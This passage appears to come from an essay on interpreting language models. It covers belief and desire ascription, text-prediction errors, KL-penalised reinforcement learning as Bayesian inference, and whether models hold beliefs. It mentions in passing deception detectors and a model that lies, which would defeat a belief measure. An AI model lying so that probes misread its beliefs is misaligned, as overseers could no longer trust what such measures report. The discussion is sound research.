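The researchers then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs those heads produce for a prompt of correct sums. Gemma went back to ordinary addition and got every sum right. Ye and colleagues propose that the network computes the ordinary sum in its early layers and that these later heads add one. If so, a model that answers 8 can still work out 7.

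### Free desires

An interpreter can easily explain the answer 8 by saying that the model knows 5+2 is 7 but wants to follow the pattern. The proposed mechanism even makes this description rather natural.

But we can explain any answer this way by choosing a suitable desire. If the model answers 7, we can say it wants to tell the truth, and if it answers 6, we can say it wants to mislead. In general, we can ascribe a desire that gives a value of 1 to whatever the model does and 0 to everything else, which makes its behaviour optimal. Free desires therefore play the same role in the intentional stance as free priors do in the Bayesian account.

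Desires can also compensate for beliefs. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the user wants the pattern continued or the true sum. If p is the probability that the user wants the pattern, the agent should answer 8 when

    p · u(8) > (1 − p) · u(7)

where u(8) and u(7) are the values it places on giving each answer when the user wants it. One agent might have p = 0.8 and value the two equally. Another might have p = 0.2 and value continuing the pattern 16 times as much. The left side is four times the right side for both agents, so this choice can't tell us which beliefs and desires an agent has.

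Rational analysis of a pretrained model gives the interpreter less freedom than the intentional stance does, because engineers set the model's goal. Under the intentional stance, the interpreter chooses which beliefs and desires to attribute to the model. It is fairly clear what a mouse ought to want, but nobody has an equally good list for a language model.

The interpreter can make the ascription testable by settling on a desire before trying more prompts. A model that wants to follow patterns should also continue a list of false capital cities, even if a note says the earlier lines are mistakes. A model that wants to give users what they ask for should change its answer after the note. This test would help us choose between the two desires, but a pure text predictor would probably change its answer too, since people who write such notes usually give correct answers afterwards.

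### Errors that suit a text predictor

From the intentional stance, a wrong answer to a simple question needs a special explanation, but rational analysis can sometimes predict it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Anderson's approach to language models. When a model does mathematics, they describe it as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

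They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. GPT-4's preference for 30 when counting letters fits the second prediction. GPT-4 also reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the correct output was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

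The first prediction also held. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of the correct answer, 490.2.

Bayes' rule explains why probable answers have an advantage. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

    P(input | output) · P(output)

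When a model decodes a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the likelihood should determine the answer. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some weight to other messages. Suppose it treats the input as 100 times more likely under the correct message than under a rival, but the rival is 1,000 times more common as text. The rival's posterior probability is then 10 times that of the correct message.

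Even a text predictor would avoid this error if it had no limits, because it would know the cipher exactly. The error makes sense only given the network's imperfect knowledge of the cipher, so the explanation is resource-rational. It is still better than an explanation that assumes the model is trying to decode the message, because it also predicts which messages the model will get wrong.

The same researchers later tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but the gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made some of the tasks harder.

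When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, it was almost always right but used far more reasoning tokens. An agent trying to answer correctly would also spend longer on a variant it found harder, so this result fits both rationality assumptions. The result is two years old and may not apply to current models.

### Ideal predictors of irrational writers

A perfect predictor can still produce irrational text. Suppose a gambler logs flips of a fair coin and writes down a guess before each one. After three heads in a row, the gambler guesses tails 80% of the time, mistakenly believing that tails is due. At that point, a perfect predictor of the log gives tails a probability of 80% as the next guess and 50% as the next result. Guesses sampled from the predictor will show the gambler's fallacy as often as the gambler's own guesses do. A reader who took them as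 the predictor's own opinions would attribute an irrational belief to it, even though its predictions are correct.

We therefore have to say whether the training process, the network or the character whose words the network writes is supposed to be rational. The training process may be good at reducing loss, and the network may predict as a Bayesian would, whether the character is careful, confused or joking. In the off-by-one prompt, a predictor that answers 8 is correctly predicting a writer who is either bad at sums or playing a game.

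The intentional stance is often most useful for predicting the character a model is playing. If a model is writing as a cautious doctor, we can predict its next sentence from what a cautious doctor would believe and want. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ascribing beliefs to language models can be much harder than ascribing them to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

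*The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares this problem with one in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to decide whether strange behaviour in another culture is irrational. It recommends their pragmatic, pluralist approach, which allows non-rational explanations when they work better. The off-by-one case seems to need more than one kind of explanation. A wish to follow the pattern may explain why a model answers 8, but it doesn't explain why Gemma follows the rule so much less often with four examples than with 16.

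### How reinforcement learning changes the ideal

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, they give its outputs a numerical reward, often based on human ratings, and adjust the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. Many also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions. If π₀ is the pretrained distribution over outputs, π the new distribution and r(x) the reward for output x, training then maximises

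    (average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

    π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

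    β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

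Suppose a pretrained model gives 8 a probability of 0.98 and 7 a probability of 0.01 after the three false sums. The reward is 1 for the true sum and 0 for anything else. The best distribution then depends on β:

| Strength of the penalty, β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 7 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the output with the highest reward. This is fine for an arithmetic problem, but Korbak and colleagues argue that in general it destroys the variety of a model's outputs.

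This brings the two assumptions somewhat closer, because the ideal output now depends on something like a preference as well as the statistics of text. But the reward is not evidence about arithmetic or who wrote the prompt. If the raters preferred the pattern, the same formula would favour 8. The reward is also the developers' goal, which the network may or may not have adopted as a desire.

An interpreter could also mistake a habit from pretraining for a desire. In inverse planning, the rule for choosing actions is the formula for π* with a uniform prior over actions. At β = 0.5, the model in the table answers 8 92% of the time. An interpreter who used inverse planning and ignored the pretrained model would conclude that the model valued 8 more than 7, although its training rewarded only 7.

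Actual training may not reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used no KL penalty and measured what happened to a model's probabilities. They pretrained small transformers on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails. After each failure, the player must decide whether to try the key again or switch to a hammer, which works only if the lock has changed. The player in most of the training games switched with a probability equal to the posterior probability of a changed lock, so an ideal predictor of those games would do the same. Switching is the better choice once that probability exceeds about 44%.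 For locks that change 5% of the time, the results were:

| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability that the lock has changed | 21% | 57% |
| Pretrained model's probability of switching | 22% | 56% |
| Probability of switching after reinforcement learning | 10% | 77% |
| Better choice | Keep the key | Switch |

Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to make the better choice, but it moved their output probabilities away from the posterior. Reading the 77% as the model's degree of belief that the lock had changed would now overestimate that belief by 20 percentage points. The trained models are better described as agents than the pretrained ones were, but their output probabilities are a worse guide to what an ideal observer would believe.

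Reward did not always produce the better choice. In other experiments, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rare in the pretraining games. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. But at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as much training. Someone who predicted the models' behaviour from the reward alone would have expected them to switch. To explain why they didn't, we have to take the design stance and consider the training process, which can reinforce a strategy only if the model already tries it often enough to succeed.

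### From Bayesian prediction to belief

If a model infers latent tasks as a Bayesian would, it is tempting to conclude that it has beliefs. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model's predictions match the posterior predictive.
2. A model whose predictions match carries the posterior in its internal states and uses it.
3. An internal state that carries a posterior probability and guides the output is a degree of belief.
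4. These beliefs are about the world and not just about text.

The first premise is well supported for small transformers on simple tasks with a known prior. For large language models, the evidence is mixed.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, since a lookup table could give the same predictions. It needs evidence from inside the network, and that evidence so far covers only a few tasks. Someone who accepts Dennett's account would not need this premise, because on that account reliable prediction of behaviour is enough for belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also want to ground interpretation in behaviour, because they consider methods that map internal states onto beliefs and desires too fragile.

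The behaviour then has to include more than good predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that philosophers in Dennett's tradition ascribe beliefs and desires together, using beliefs to explain how a system pursues its goals. A transformer that only predicts coin flips leaves very little to explain in this way. Agents that write and debug software over many steps leave much more, although Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agents' goals come from the user's prompt.

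In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) object to the third premise. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but the snow has no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a pretrained model are defective only if they contribute to bad predictions. A false picture of the world would not be defective if it helped the model learn its training data more efficiently. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states of a purely pretrained model are not beliefs, even if they represent the world.

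This objection is strong when the supposed belief is about arithmetic, but weaker when it is about the latent task. A model that treated the off-by-one list as ordinary addition would be wrong about the list and would have a higher log loss as a result. Being right about the source of a text and predicting the text well usually go together. But a model can predict well and still be wrong about the source, because training doesn't favour one account of the source over another if both always lead to the same predictions.

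Even if we accept that the model has beliefs about the latent task, the fourth premise is a problem. A probability of 98% for 8 is at most a belief about how the list continues, not a belief that 5+2=8. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to such objections that a model can represent the world as a way of predicting text. For example, it will predict a physics textbook better if it has some understanding of physics. That is plausible, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model may represent the world for this purpose. But they argue that the standard for such a representation is still how well it helps the model learn the data, not whether it is true.

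They think further training can change the standard. If raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. They acknowledge the worry that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of a model's degree of belief in a statement. They ask the model whether the statement is true and add up the probabilities of all answers that agree and all answers that disagree:

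    degree of belief = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

If a model agrees that 5+2=7 with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. A model could therefore continue the list with 8 and still count as believing that the sum is 7. But the question is also text for the model to continue. After three false sums, a good predictor might expect the writer to keep giving false answers and say "no". Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure captures only revealed belief and would not work for a model that lies.

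Philosophers also disagree about whether models revise their beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that Bayesian updating applies to present language models as a norm of rationality, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. The changes of belief they discuss come from retraining or editing the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, citing Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning, say that a model with fixed weights can learn from its prompt, even if it forgets afterwards. They are answering an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence, which fixed weights might seem to prevent.

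The off-by-one prompt supports them to some extent, because each line is evidence about the rule and a model's predictions respond to it. But the change is in the model's expectation about the list. To show that models revise beliefs about the world in the same way, we would need cases where the prompt contains evidence about the world and the model uses it for more than continuing the text.

### Does incoherence rule out belief?

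Language models contradict themselves, and some of their predictions fail the martingale test. This alone doesn't show that they have no beliefs, since people also have contradictory beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational, which means falling short of norms that apply, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and being arational, which means that the norms don't apply at all, as with a toaster.

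A model can predict its training text as well as possible and still give incoherent answers. Suppose that when someone online asks whether a diet works, 70% of the replies are "yes", and when someone asks whether it fails to work, 60% are "yes", because people tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. The best predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the first question and 0.6 after the second. These probabilities are coherent as predictions of replies to two different questions, but not as degrees of belief in a statement and its negation, because they add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

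An agent that aims at the truth has a reason to correct incoherent degrees of belief. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between degrees of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Degrees of belief of 0.7 that the diet works and 0.6 that it doesn't score 0.45 if it works and 0.65 if it doesn't. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the score in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent degrees of belief, there are coherent ones that do better whatever the truth is. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to models trained for truthfulness but not to models that are only pretrained. An assistant can therefore be irrational in giving the same pair of answers that would be good prediction from a pretrained model.

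Experiments can test whether ascribing beliefs helps to predict an imperfectly coherent model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a single belief state could account for a model's different outputs in one-shot decision problems. Highly capable models were coherent enough for this approach to predict their behaviour well, but it was not necessarily useful for early language models. The paper leaves open whether these models really have beliefs.

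Some philosophical criticism would remain no matter how well such predictions worked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, so adopting it is not evidence that a model has beliefs. That is true of merely adopting the stance, but for Dennett, a system has beliefs if the stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behavior. The remaining question is how wide that range is, since one-shot decisions are a small part of what a believer does.

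Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. One of their replies is that each session creates a separate agent, so an agent that plays chess in one session need not share any goals with an agent that writes poems in another.

This reply is reasonable for sessions with different tasks, but it also lets the interpreter choose when a change in behaviour counts as a change of agent. If every change counts, no inconsistency can be evidence against the ascription. The interpreter should therefore test the ascription within a single session. If the model believes that 5+2=7 and answers 8 because it is playing along with the list, it should give the right total when the user later asks what to pay for two items that cost $5 and $2. If it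 answers $8, the interpreter should reconsider the ascribed belief before adding another desire to preserve it.
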